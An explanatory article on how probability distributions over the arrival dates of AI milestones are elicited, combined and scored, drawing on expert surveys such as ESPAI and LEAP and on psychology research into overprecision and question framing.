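# Forecasting when AI milestones will arrive: eliciting, combining and scoring probability distributions over dates

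## What it means to forecast a date as a distribution

AI timeline forecasts are judgements about when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, which is a stated ability such as driving a truck or doing every task that human workers do. The forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters and models that extend measured trends. Governments, companies and researchers use them to judge how long they have to prepare.

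A single year is an incomplete answer to the question of when AI will do X. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey whose respondents, as a group, gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. Anyone who repeats only "2047" leaves out the earlier date, which a government deciding whether to act now may need more. A year given alone is also ambiguous, because it could be the date of an even chance, the single most likely year, or the year by which the speaker would be nearly sure.

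A probability with a deadline, such as "30% by 2030", has a clear meaning but leaves out how likely the milestone is by any other date. One forecaster might say 30% by 2030 and 95% by 2035 because she thinks the remaining obstacles are small and only the schedule is in doubt. Another might say 30% by 2030 and 35% by 2060 because he thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall for a very long time. They give the same answer for 2030 but should plan quite differently for 2035. A date distribution shows this difference because the forecaster spreads 100% of the probability over the possible dates and "never".

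### One invented curve

Here is such a forecast for an imaginary milestone, made at the end of 2026. The middle column is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(t), which is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t.

| By the end of | F(t) | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 5 |
| 2030 | 30% | 10 |
| 2035 | 50% | 4 |
| 2045 | 70% | 2 |
| 2065 | 80% | 0.5 |
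| 2100 | 90% | about 0.3 |

The last 10% belongs to "never". Between rows the forecaster spreads her points evenly.

A quantile is the date at which this curve reaches a given probability. The 10% quantile is the end of 2028, the 50% quantile, or median, is the end of 2035, and the 90% quantile is the end of 2100. The mode is the most likely time of arrival. Here it is 2029–2030, which has the most probability per year, at ten points, and comes well before the median.

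A common measure of spread is the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles, which here runs from the middle of 2030 to the end of 2055. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) drew such ranges for AI milestones and cautioned that they show how unsure respondents were about the date, not the margin of error around the survey's average. Polling more people would therefore not by itself narrow them.

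A yes-or-no forecast with a deadline is one point on the curve. The answer to "Will it arrive by the end of 2030?" is the height of the curve at that date, 30%. The answer to "By what year do you give it an even chance?" is the date at which the curve reaches 50%. Much published disagreement about AI is easier to follow when each statement is placed on its curve. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had earlier given it a 50% chance before 2029, so his median was the end of 2028. Everyone in the group now thinks it will "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means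 that F, drawn only for worlds without a slowdown, is above one half at the end of 2027.

### What is peculiar to arrival dates

Once a milestone has arrived it stays arrived, so the cumulative probability F can rise or stay level at later dates but never fall. Waiting also changes the forecast, because a milestone that has not yet arrived can only arrive in the future. If 2028 ends without the milestone, the forecaster must remove the 10 percentage points she had put on 2027 and 2028 and scale up the other 90 to total 100. Her chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 30% to 20/90, about 22%. Her median moves from the end of 2035 to the middle of 2038, and her probability of "never" rises from 10% to 11%. These changes come only from learning that the milestone had not arrived by the end of 2028. A median that moves later is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the earlier forecast was foolish.

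Because the milestone can't arrive in the past but has no latest possible date, the distribution usually has a long right tail, a thin stretch of probability over very late dates. The tail has little effect on the median but makes the mean much later. In the invented curve, the mean date over the 90 points that have dates is in late 2041. The same person could therefore answer "2030", "2035" or "2041" to the question "when?" while reporting the same beliefs.

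The effect also appears across people. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, while the means were 2036, 2081 and 2183. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few late answers could move a mean centuries later, but no answer could move it much earlier.

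A forecaster may also put some probability on the milestone never arriving. The mean date is then undefined, but the median still exists as long as "never" holds less than half of the probability. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" at each of three probabilities. Of 170 respondents, 2 ticked it at 10%, 7 at 50% and 28 at 90%. Ticking it at 90% implies only a belief that the milestone has more than a one-in-ten chance of never arriving. The published medians leave these answers out. If the other 142 respondents all gave a year, the published 90% median of 2075 is the median of those 142 years. Counting the 28 as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the years given, so the 90% median for the whole group would be 2075 or later.

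Older polls treated "never" more crudely. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results of a vote at a 2006 Dartmouth conference on the future of AI. Asked for the earliest that machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 of 123 people (41%) chose "never". A voter who thought there was a 30% chance that machines would never do this had no way to record that probability.

Some forecasters split a date forecast into whether the milestone will happen and, if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human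 labor. The median expert gave 80%. Supposing that it happens, the experts put the median at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A forecaster who held exactly these numbers would give arrival by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, halfway between its values at 2050 and 2065, which happens around 2057. That is about seven years after the conditional median, which leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

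Other conditions have a similar but less obvious effect. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This excludes wars and collapses from the forecast, which removes some of the probability that would otherwise go to "late" or "never".

### The yearly hazard

A forecaster can also describe the same beliefs one year at a time, using hazards. The hazard for a year is the chance that the milestone arrives in that year, given that it has not arrived before. For year n it is [F(n) − F(n−1)] / [1 − F(n−1)], the probability assigned to that year divided by the probability that the milestone has not arrived when the year begins.

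If the hazard is a constant 5% a year, the chance of no arrival is 0.95 after one year, 0.95 × 0.95 after two years, and 0.95ⁿ after n years. The chance of arrival is about 23% after five years and 40% after ten. It is 48.7% after thirteen years and 51.2% after fourteen, so the median is about 14 years away. The 90% date is about 45 years away and the average wait is 20 years, but the most likely year is the next one, because each later year has a probability below 5%. People often picture something remote when they hear "5% a year" and something close when they hear "most likely next year", though both phrases describe the same distribution.

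Under a constant hazard, waiting does not bring the median any nearer. If five years pass with no arrival, the median is still 14 years away. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks. A forecaster with a constant hazard of about 2.7% a year would give that answer every year without contradicting herself, but she would be admitting that she had learned nothing in the meantime about whether the milestone was getting closer.

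Few people who follow AI believe in a constant hazard. In the invented curve, the hazard is 5% in 2027, rises to 12.5% in 2030 and falls to 1.7% by 2046. This forecaster thinks that current progress might well reach the milestone, but that if it doesn't, the wait will be long. Someone who expected steady improvement toward a known threshold would give a hazard that keeps rising. Asking a forecaster for her hazards is a good way to check whether she believes what her quantiles imply.

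### What makes a date forecast good

In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, a 2004 paper on weather prediction, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a method calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with frequency p. Suppose a forecaster published a probability distribution over arrival dates for each of forty milestones, and all forty dates are now known. If she was calibrated, about four milestones arrived before her 10% dates, about twenty before her medians and about thirty-six before her 90% dates. A single arrival gives very little evidence about whether a forecaster is calibrated.

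Sharpness is how tightly a forecaster concentrates her probability, and one can measure it before the outcome is known. It matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre changed each round. An "ideal" forecaster knew the centre each time. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same broad curve every round, based on the long-run record. Both passed the standard check for calibration, though the climatological forecaster's ranges were about 1.4 times as wide. A third forecaster very nearly passed even though every forecast was wrong, because some were too early, some too late and some too wide, and the errors cancelled. A climatological forecaster of AI milestones would work out how long past milestones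 had taken and use that one curve for poker, laundry and theorem proving. Gneiting and colleagues sum up the aim as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

To pay or rank forecasters, an organiser has to turn this aim into a score. The obvious rule, awarding 100 points whenever the arrival date falls inside a forecaster's range, rewards needlessly wide ranges. The owner of the invented curve would expect 50 points from the range mid-2030 to 2055 and 90 from the range 2027 to 2100. Widening the range never lowers her score, so a respondent scored this way on Müller and Bostrom's form would have done best to enter 2012 and 5000. Rewarding only narrowness also fails, because everyone would then name a single day.

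A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes. Some sensible-looking scores fail this test, even on a yes-or-no question. Suppose she believes there is a 30% chance of arrival by 2030, and she receives as many points as the percentage she put on whatever happened. Saying 30% earns her 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 58 points on average, while saying 0% earns 70, so the score rewards exaggeration. If her score is instead a penalty equal to the square of the gap between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for arrival, 0 for none), her average penalty is 0.30 for saying 0%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.21 for saying 30%, which is the lowest possible. Proper scores for ranges and for whole probability curves also reward honest reporting, by balancing a penalty for width against a penalty for missing. These scores remove the incentive to misreport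 her beliefs, but they cannot give her knowledge she lacks.

### How surveys came to ask for three dates

Researchers began asking AI experts for points on a probability curve fairly recently. In a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated the number of years until computers showed adult human intelligence, and the 2006 Dartmouth vote offered bands of years. By 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were asking 35 people at a conference for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom put almost the same question to about 550 people in four groups, including the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, and 170 replied. In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They stated that the ideal answer to a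 "when" question is a CDF. They asked some respondents for dates at the three probabilities and others for probabilities at 10, 25 and 50 years. The two framings are logically equivalent but drew different answers. Their milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked only for most professions at a typical person's level. That survey became the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run ever since with almost entirely identical questions, according to its *FAQ*. The survey drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports, 1,580 in 2024.

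## Ways of asking a forecaster for a distribution over dates

Experts seldom have a complete probability curve in mind before a survey, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in a study that collected experts' beliefs about steel production. The organiser has to build the curve from a few answers. How the organiser asks determines which parts of the curve those answers describe, and can also change the answers themselves.

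### Dates for set probabilities, or probabilities for set dates

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the organiser sets the probabilities and the forecaster gives the dates. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" and repeated the question for 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, the organiser sets the dates. The 2022 survey asked "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?" and repeated the question for 20 and 40 years. For single occupations and for full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning that every occupation could be fully automated, the horizons were 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts gives each respondent the same framing throughout the survey to reduce confusion.

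Both methods give three points on the forecaster's CDF, but usually not the same three. Suppose the forecaster with the invented curve answers at the end of 2026. Asked for dates, she says 2, 9 and 74 years. Asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, she says about 52%, 71% and 80%. The first of these probabilities is for 2036, after the steepest part of her curve, so they don't show that she gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2030. The dates cover the early years, but leave a gap of 65 years between her median and her 90% date.

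An organiser who sets the years therefore has to guess where forecasters' cumulative probability curves rise. If the earliest horizon on a form is ten years, someone who expects a milestone in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2034 could both write 90% for that horizon.

Both framings produce answers that do not fit any cumulative distribution. A respondent may give 15 years for the 10% date and 10 years for the 50% date, although F cannot decrease. When asked about fixed years, she may give 30% within 10 years and 20% within 20. She might have made a mistake, or read the second question as asking only about the second decade, in which case her probability for 20 years is 50%. An organiser will get different results depending on whether they drop such answers, sort them into order or add them together.

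A forecaster who gives a probability of exactly zero to the next ten years could not consistently raise it on any evidence, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Most people who type 0% probably mean "well under 1%". An answer of 100% for 40 years rules out "later" and "never". Under the fixed-probabilities framing, someone who gives "never" a 15% chance has no 90% date, but the 2022 form offered only a box for a number of years, which she could leave blank or fill with a huge invented number. AI Impacts reports that respondents to the 2023 survey skipped few questions, and that the one they skipped most, at 10%, asked for the number of years until machines could do an AI researcher's job. Those who skipped it may have meant "never", had no idea, or been impatient.

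Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two framings on quantities they could check. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas and colleagues (2008) had 72 students forecast temperatures in Palo Alto using both methods. In one, students gave the temperatures at their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. In the other, they named a total range and then gave probabilities at points 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the way along it. Asking for probabilities at fixed temperatures had a "slight but consistent superiority". The answers were more often in the right order and better fitted 345 past temperatures. This method was also a little faster, and 50 of the 72 students preferred it.

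An older experiment, Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, pointed the other way. Of four experienced weather forecasters in Denver, two gave temperatures at seven quantiles, and two gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width around a median. The quantile forecasts came much closer to the observed frequencies, but with two people using each method, the difference could come from the people. Dong and colleagues reviewed both experiments and concluded that neither method had proved more accurate. They recommend asking for probabilities where a quantity has natural limits, because experts outside statistics may not know what a quantile is. Where it has no upper limit, they suggest either asking for quantiles or having the expert name an upper limit first. An arrival date has no upper limit, so their advice for AI milestones leans towards quantiles or a range that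 the forecaster sets herself.

### A range, then the chance that it holds

A forecaster can also name an early date and a late date and say how likely the milestone is to arrive between them. Mandel and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested a version that asks for a low value, a high value, a confidence rating and a best guess. In three experiments with 550 people, they asked for the best guess before or after the range. The order did not affect how well confidence matched accuracy.

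This method doesn't show how a forecaster divides the remaining probability between dates before and after the range. The forecaster with the invented curve would give the years 2029 to 2045 a 60% chance, with 10% before the range and 30% after it. A reader who split the remaining 40% evenly would think she gave a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, twice her actual figure. The organiser needs at least one more answer, such as the chance that the milestone arrives before the range begins.

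The larger difficulty is that people make their ranges too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. In a dissertation on this problem, Haran reports that ranges meant to hold the answer 90% of the time typically hold it about 50% of the time. Overprecision depends strongly on who chooses the range. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found in 1999 that people were far more overconfident when they had to produce a range at a stated confidence than when they judged the probability of a statement, such as whether the population of Burma exceeds a certain figure. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that this comparison is weakened because the statement concerns only one end of the distribution, while the range concerns both.

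In one experiment, twenty students produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Twenty others saw those ranges and gave the probability that each contained the true figure. These judges overstated the hit rate by about 10 percentage points on average, and the students who had produced the ranges overstated it by significantly more. When the judges then produced ranges of their own, they became as overconfident as the first group. Winman, Hansson and Juslin went on to report, in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), that having people judge ranges instead of producing them "almost abolished" overconfidence.

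Hansson and colleagues explain the difference by how little people remember. Suppose a student can recall the populations of three other Asian countries and gives the smallest and largest as her 100% range for Burma. If Burma is a typical Asian country, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so half the time it will rank first or last and fall outside her range. In a simulation using real population figures, 100% ranges built from three remembered countries contained the true figure only half the time. Judging someone else's range is easier, because the share of remembered cases that fall inside it is a nearly unbiased estimate of the probability. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who bases her range for an AI milestone on three earlier milestones would miss half the time, even if the new one were no different in kind.

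Mandelkern and a co-author offer another explanation. People trade accuracy against informativeness when they guess, and a request for a range encourages them to be informative. In the paper's example, three candidates for mayor have chances of 45%, 35% and 20%. A guess that named all three as possible winners would be certain to be right but useless. On this account, a forecaster who writes "2030 to 2040" may well know that the milestone could come much later, but think "2028 to 2100" would be a silly reply. Prompting the forecaster for more past cases would help if the problem is memory, but if the forecaster is trying to be informative, the organiser should ask for a probability, which does not allow a vague answer.

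Some procedures combine the two tasks. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes one by Winman and colleagues, in which the organiser proposes a range and the forecaster gives the probability that the answer falls within it. If the target is 80% and she gives 45%, the organiser proposes wider ranges until she reaches 80%. The resulting ranges were less overprecise, but people went back to narrow ones as soon as they had to produce their own.

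### Percentages and chips in date bins

Haran and colleagues reasoned that people overlook extreme values unless prompted to consider them. They divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked people to assign each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. To get a 90% range, they started from the most likely bin and added its neighbours until the total reached 90%.

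In one experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead in three ways: giving a 90% range, giving separate 5% and 95% quantiles, and assigning probabilities to nine bins. The ranges and the quantiles each contained the true temperature 74% of the time, and the ranges derived from the bins contained it 88% of the time. In a second experiment, 116 online participants forecast a temperature in Washington, DC. Ranges derived from bins contained the true temperature 74% of the time, compared with 29% for ranges that participants gave directly. In a third experiment, the closest to a date forecast, 334 people estimated the years in which sixteen twentieth-century American presidents first won election, using either a 90% range or ten bins of one decade each. The ranges they gave directly averaged 18 years wide and contained the true year 54% of the time.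 Those derived from the bins averaged 36 years wide and contained it 77% of the time, still short of 90%.

In none of the experiments were the midpoints of the bin-based ranges significantly closer to the truth than those of the ordinary ranges. A forecaster who thinks an AI milestone is thirty years away when it is five years away would give a wider distribution with bins, but centre it on much the same wrong date.

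The layout of the bins also affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, Haran and colleagues varied the total range and the number of bins. People with twenty bins put some probability on 6.4 of them on average, and people with ten put some on 4.2. Halving the bin width less than doubled the number of bins people used, so their ranges became narrower. When the bins were 10°F wide, doubling the total range made no difference. If people treat dates the same way, a form with five-year bins would produce narrower distributions than one with ten-year bins.

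Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that filling in bins makes people less confident. They suspected that people feel obliged to put something in most bins, even ones they consider impossible, which widens the range without changing what they believe. They ran ten preregistered studies that measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one, 583 American football fans guessed how many points a team would score, then filled in eight bins, gave a 90% range or did neither. All of them rated their confidence, gave the chance that their guess was within five points, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet on their guess worth 40 cents. Filling in bins usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons think that dividing up the probability reinforces what people already believe. They also failed to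 reproduce a result from the presidents experiment, in which people gave wider ordinary ranges after working with bins.

Haran and colleagues measured how often the submitted distribution covered the truth, while Hu and Simmons measured how strongly people trusted their best guess. A person could submit a wider distribution and still become more confident in its centre. A survey of AI timelines uses the submitted distribution, so the better coverage counts in favour of bins. But if the extra width comes partly from people putting a little probability in every bin, it depends on how many bins the form has. A respondent who puts 2% in every bin after 2050 gives those years 4% when there are two such bins and 10% when there are five.

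Experts can also assign probabilities to bins by placing physical chips in them. For its *Dietary reference values for sodium* (2019), the European Food Safety Authority gave each expert 20 chips, each worth 5%, to spread over the bins. The experts then worked out a joint histogram. In interviews for *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs Regarding the Treatment of Ovine Footrot?*, vets used five-pence coins and adhesive putty, so that they could easily move a coin after seeing the picture they had made. According to *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, this visual feedback is the method's main advantage over asking for quantiles.

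With 20 chips, the smallest nonzero probability a forecaster can express is 5%, so someone who gives the next two years a 1% chance has to enter 0% or 5%. The heights of the stacks can also mislead when bins cover different numbers of years. The forecaster with the invented curve would put four chips in each of 2029–2030, 2031–2035 and 2036–2045. The stacks would be equally tall, although her probability per year falls from 10 percentage points to 4 and then to 2. Bins of equal length would show the fall, but two-year bins up to 2100 would take 37 columns for 20 chips. An organiser can instead make each column's height equal to its probability per year. The form also needs separate bins for "after 2100" and "never" so that forecasters can assign probability to those outcomes.

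Forecasters can infer from preset bins which dates the organiser thinks plausible. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, avoid this by asking for several single-number predictions and paying for each one under a different rule, so that the most profitable answer to each is a different quantile. Participants never have to state a probability. However, the organiser can pay only once the outcome is known, so the payments give forecasters little incentive now if the milestone is in 2050.

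### Curves drawn on a screen

Forecasting websites often let people shape the whole curve. On Metaculus, where members of the public forecast events, the user starts with a bell-shaped curve and adjusts it with three handles. The middle handle shifts the curve along the axis, and the outer two widen it and make it lean to one side. Crosetto and De Haan (2022), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, built a close imitation of this interface because they could not obtain the site's code. They compared it with three other interfaces in a test on 372 people recruited online: a slider for each bin, a typed number for each bin, and a "click-and-drag" tool in which the user places points and the software joins them into a curve.

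In the main test, participants copied distributions instead of making their own forecasts. They had 45 or 15 seconds to copy each of 24 targets, some symmetric, some lopsided, some with two peaks and some with random noise. Participants were paid more for closer copies. People using click-and-drag earned $2.92 on average, compared with $2.35 for bin sliders, $2.23 for the three handles and $2.17 for typed numbers. The three handles did best only when the target was erratic and the time was short, probably because the starting bell curve was already a reasonable guess.

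The three handles can't represent some AI timelines, because Crosetto and De Haan's version uses a single skewed bell curve, which always has one peak. Suppose a forecaster expects current methods to reach the milestone by 2030 if they can reach it at all, and otherwise expects a long wait for a new idea, with arrival most likely in the 2050s. Her distribution has two peaks, but the three handles only let her stretch one peak across both periods, which puts substantial probability on the 2040s, the years she thinks least likely. She can draw her curve with click-and-drag, but that method gives her no starting point.

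Copying a picture mainly tests how well people can use a tool, not whether their beliefs are sensible. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, came closer to testing beliefs by controlling the information each person saw, so that there was a correct distribution to recall. People's accuracy depended strongly on the elicitation method. Goldstein and Rothschild favour having people build the whole distribution graphically, then calculating averages and other figures from it.

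### From next month's weather to the middle of the century

The experimenters could count hits because the answers were either in a reference book or known within a month. Their participants had lived through many summers and had heard of most of the presidents. Someone forecasting HLMI has no earlier arrivals to recall, and HLMI may not arrive until after her career has ended.

The experiments show that one person's beliefs can yield quite different spreads under different formats, and that the ranges people produce themselves are the narrowest. This happened with temperatures, populations and election years, and Haran and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were also overprecise. AI researchers are probably no exception. The experiments do not show how much any format narrows a forecast about 2050, or that replacing it would make the forecast more accurate. Forecasters also can't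 judge a bin covering 2066 to 2100 from experience, the way a Pittsburgh resident can dismiss a bin for a temperature of 100°F.

After the copying task, Crosetto and De Haan asked participants to forecast the maximum temperature in New York City on 4 July 2022, a couple of weeks ahead, and on 4 July 2042. They expected about 2.3°F of warming over the twenty years, and the interface made little difference to their answers. This is mildly reassuring about the interfaces, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI milestones, because participants knew what a July day in New York is like and only had to add some warming.

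### Whether it will happen, and then when

None of these methods works well for a milestone that may never arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking the LEAP panel a two-part question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The exact definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. A footnote to the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The panelists were also forecasting a majority opinion, which could form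 some time after the system appears.

Multiplying each of the experts' conditional probabilities by their 80% chance that it happens before 2100 gives the overall curve.

| Date | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is near 2057 rather than 2050, and the other quantiles also shift. An overall probability of 25% corresponds to a conditional 31.25%, which falls around 2042 if the probability rises evenly between 2039 and 2050. An overall 75% corresponds to a conditional 93.75%, which falls somewhere between 2065 and 2100. The overall probability does not reach 90% this century. The superforecasters on the panel, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80%, and their conditional median of 2047 implies an overall probability of 40% by that year.

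These conversions are exact for one person's numbers but only approximate for a group. Suppose three panelists give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% that AGI arrives before 2100, and chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the panelists' own overall probabilities are 19%, 40% and 36%, with a median of 36%. The error could be larger or in the other direction, depending on whether the people who doubt AGI will come also expect it late. A panelist who gives AGI a 5% chance also has as much influence on the published conditional median as one who gives it 99%. An organiser with the individual answers can avoid both problems by multiplying each person's numbers before combining the results.

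The two-part question is also harder to answer. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has to estimate when it would arrive, assuming it does. If she ignores that condition and gives her overall median, the conversion counts her doubt twice and makes her forecast too late.

### Checking the answers with the forecaster

*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post about overly narrow ranges, includes a reply from the psychologist Jon Baron. From his reading of the research, Baron thinks no mathematical correction will work consistently, because the problem is psychological, but changing how people are led to think about the question might help a good deal. The remedies that follow from the experiments also change how forecasters think about the question, and they work best while the forecaster can still reply.

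An organiser can ask each forecaster both for dates at fixed probabilities and for probabilities at fixed dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 2032, 2045 and 2090 as her 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and later puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 at 5%. Her dates imply at least 10%, and about 22% if the probability rises evenly between 2032 and 2045. An organiser who points this out may learn that she gave 2032 as the earliest date she could imagine, or that she typed 5% without much thought. ESPAI gives each person only one framing, so it cannot detect such conflicts. Its organisers can compare the framings only across different people, who may differ in other ways, though with random assignment and large groups such differences should mostly average out. Adding the other framing at the end of the form for some respondents would show how often individuals contradict themselves.

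The elicitor can also show the forecaster the curve her answers imply. If straight lines join her dates, the curve puts about 3.1 percentage points of probability on each year up to 2045 and 0.9 on each year after it. The yearly hazard would drop from 5.8% in 2045 to 1.8% in 2046. She probably doesn't believe in such a drop, and on seeing it she can add a date for 70% or move her median. However, a smooth curve chosen by the software may look authoritative enough for her to accept it as her own. Crosetto and De Haan left their click-and-drag tool blank at the start to avoid this kind of influence. Showing her two different curves that pass through her points makes it clear that the software supplied the rest.

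Revision needs time and some practice. The interviews with the vets followed a set script, which began with worked examples and then gave feedback on each answer and a chance to change it. AI Impacts cannot interview the thousands of people who take ESPAI, whose 2022 form took about 15 minutes. It does test the questions beforehand on people who talk aloud as they answer, which can expose misreadings before the full survey goes out. An organiser who lets forecasters revise should also keep their original answers, to see how much the checking changed the final curve.

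## How the wording of a question moves the answers of AI researchers

ESPAI's organisers can test the effect of wording by giving different respondents different versions of a question and comparing the answers. In the 2023 round, one change of wording doubled the time that AI researchers expected to wait for HLMI, and another moved the expected date by about seventy years.

### How ESPAI assigns its questions

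In October 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to AI Impacts, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers offered participants $50 each, and 2,778 people, about 15% of those contacted, took part.

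At many points, the survey software randomly picks which of several topics, or which version of a question, each respondent sees. In 2023, 1,714 people gave timing forecasts for HLMI, 774 for FAOL, and about 250 for each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Half the respondents get the fixed-years framing and half get the fixed-probabilities framing.

The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers about a milestone and then average the curves. This adds assumptions, so the comparisons below use respondents' raw answers as well as the published averages.

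Figures are from the 2023 round unless another year is given. The title of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round ends with "sooner than we thought", so the forecast dates have probably moved earlier since 2023. The gap between two wordings can stay the same while both dates move, as happened between 2022 and 2023.

### Years against probabilities

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. That forecast combines two groups of respondents with equal weight. Among people who gave dates for set probabilities, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Among people who gave probabilities for set years, it reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057.

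The respondents' raw answers, before any curve is fitted to them, show the same gap. The table in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answer to each question about HLMI and the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles of respondents.

| Question about HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
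| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Among researchers who gave dates, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities put a median of only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Linear interpolation between the first group's three median dates gives about 23% at 10 years and 77% at 40 years, compared with the second group's 10% and 50%. The researchers who gave probabilities therefore forecast later arrival at every horizon on the form.

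If the yearly hazard were constant, a median of 17 years would mean a 4% chance of arrival each year, and a median of 34 years would mean 2%. The 17-year gap between these medians is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is the result people usually quote. It is also larger than the difference between regions, as respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

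Adamczewski's breakdown of the answers about retail salespeople suggests that wording moves forecasts about a concrete job as well as forecasts about HLMI, which is a vaguer and more remote idea. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do the job was 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. Among those who gave dates, about 85% put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier, and at least 85% put the 90% point before 2073.

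The effect has appeared in every round of the survey, and Grace (2022) says it looked very robust in 2016. In 2022 the group that gave dates forecast a wait of 29 years for HLMI and the group that gave probabilities forecast 46, again a gap of 17 years. In a later round both forecasts came forward by 11 years, from 2051 to 2040 in the first group and from 2068 to 2057 in the second. Either format therefore gives much the same estimate of how far researchers' expectations have shifted, provided the same format is used for both rounds.

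Comparing answers given in different formats is badly misleading. Comparing the 2022 answers given as probabilities with the 2023 answers given as dates would make the forecast appear to fall from 2068 to 2040, but 17 of those 28 years would come from the change in format. ESPAI's organisers apply the same caution to other people's surveys. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 took part. They reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so the post *2022 ai expert survey results* treats much of their data as not directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 rounds.

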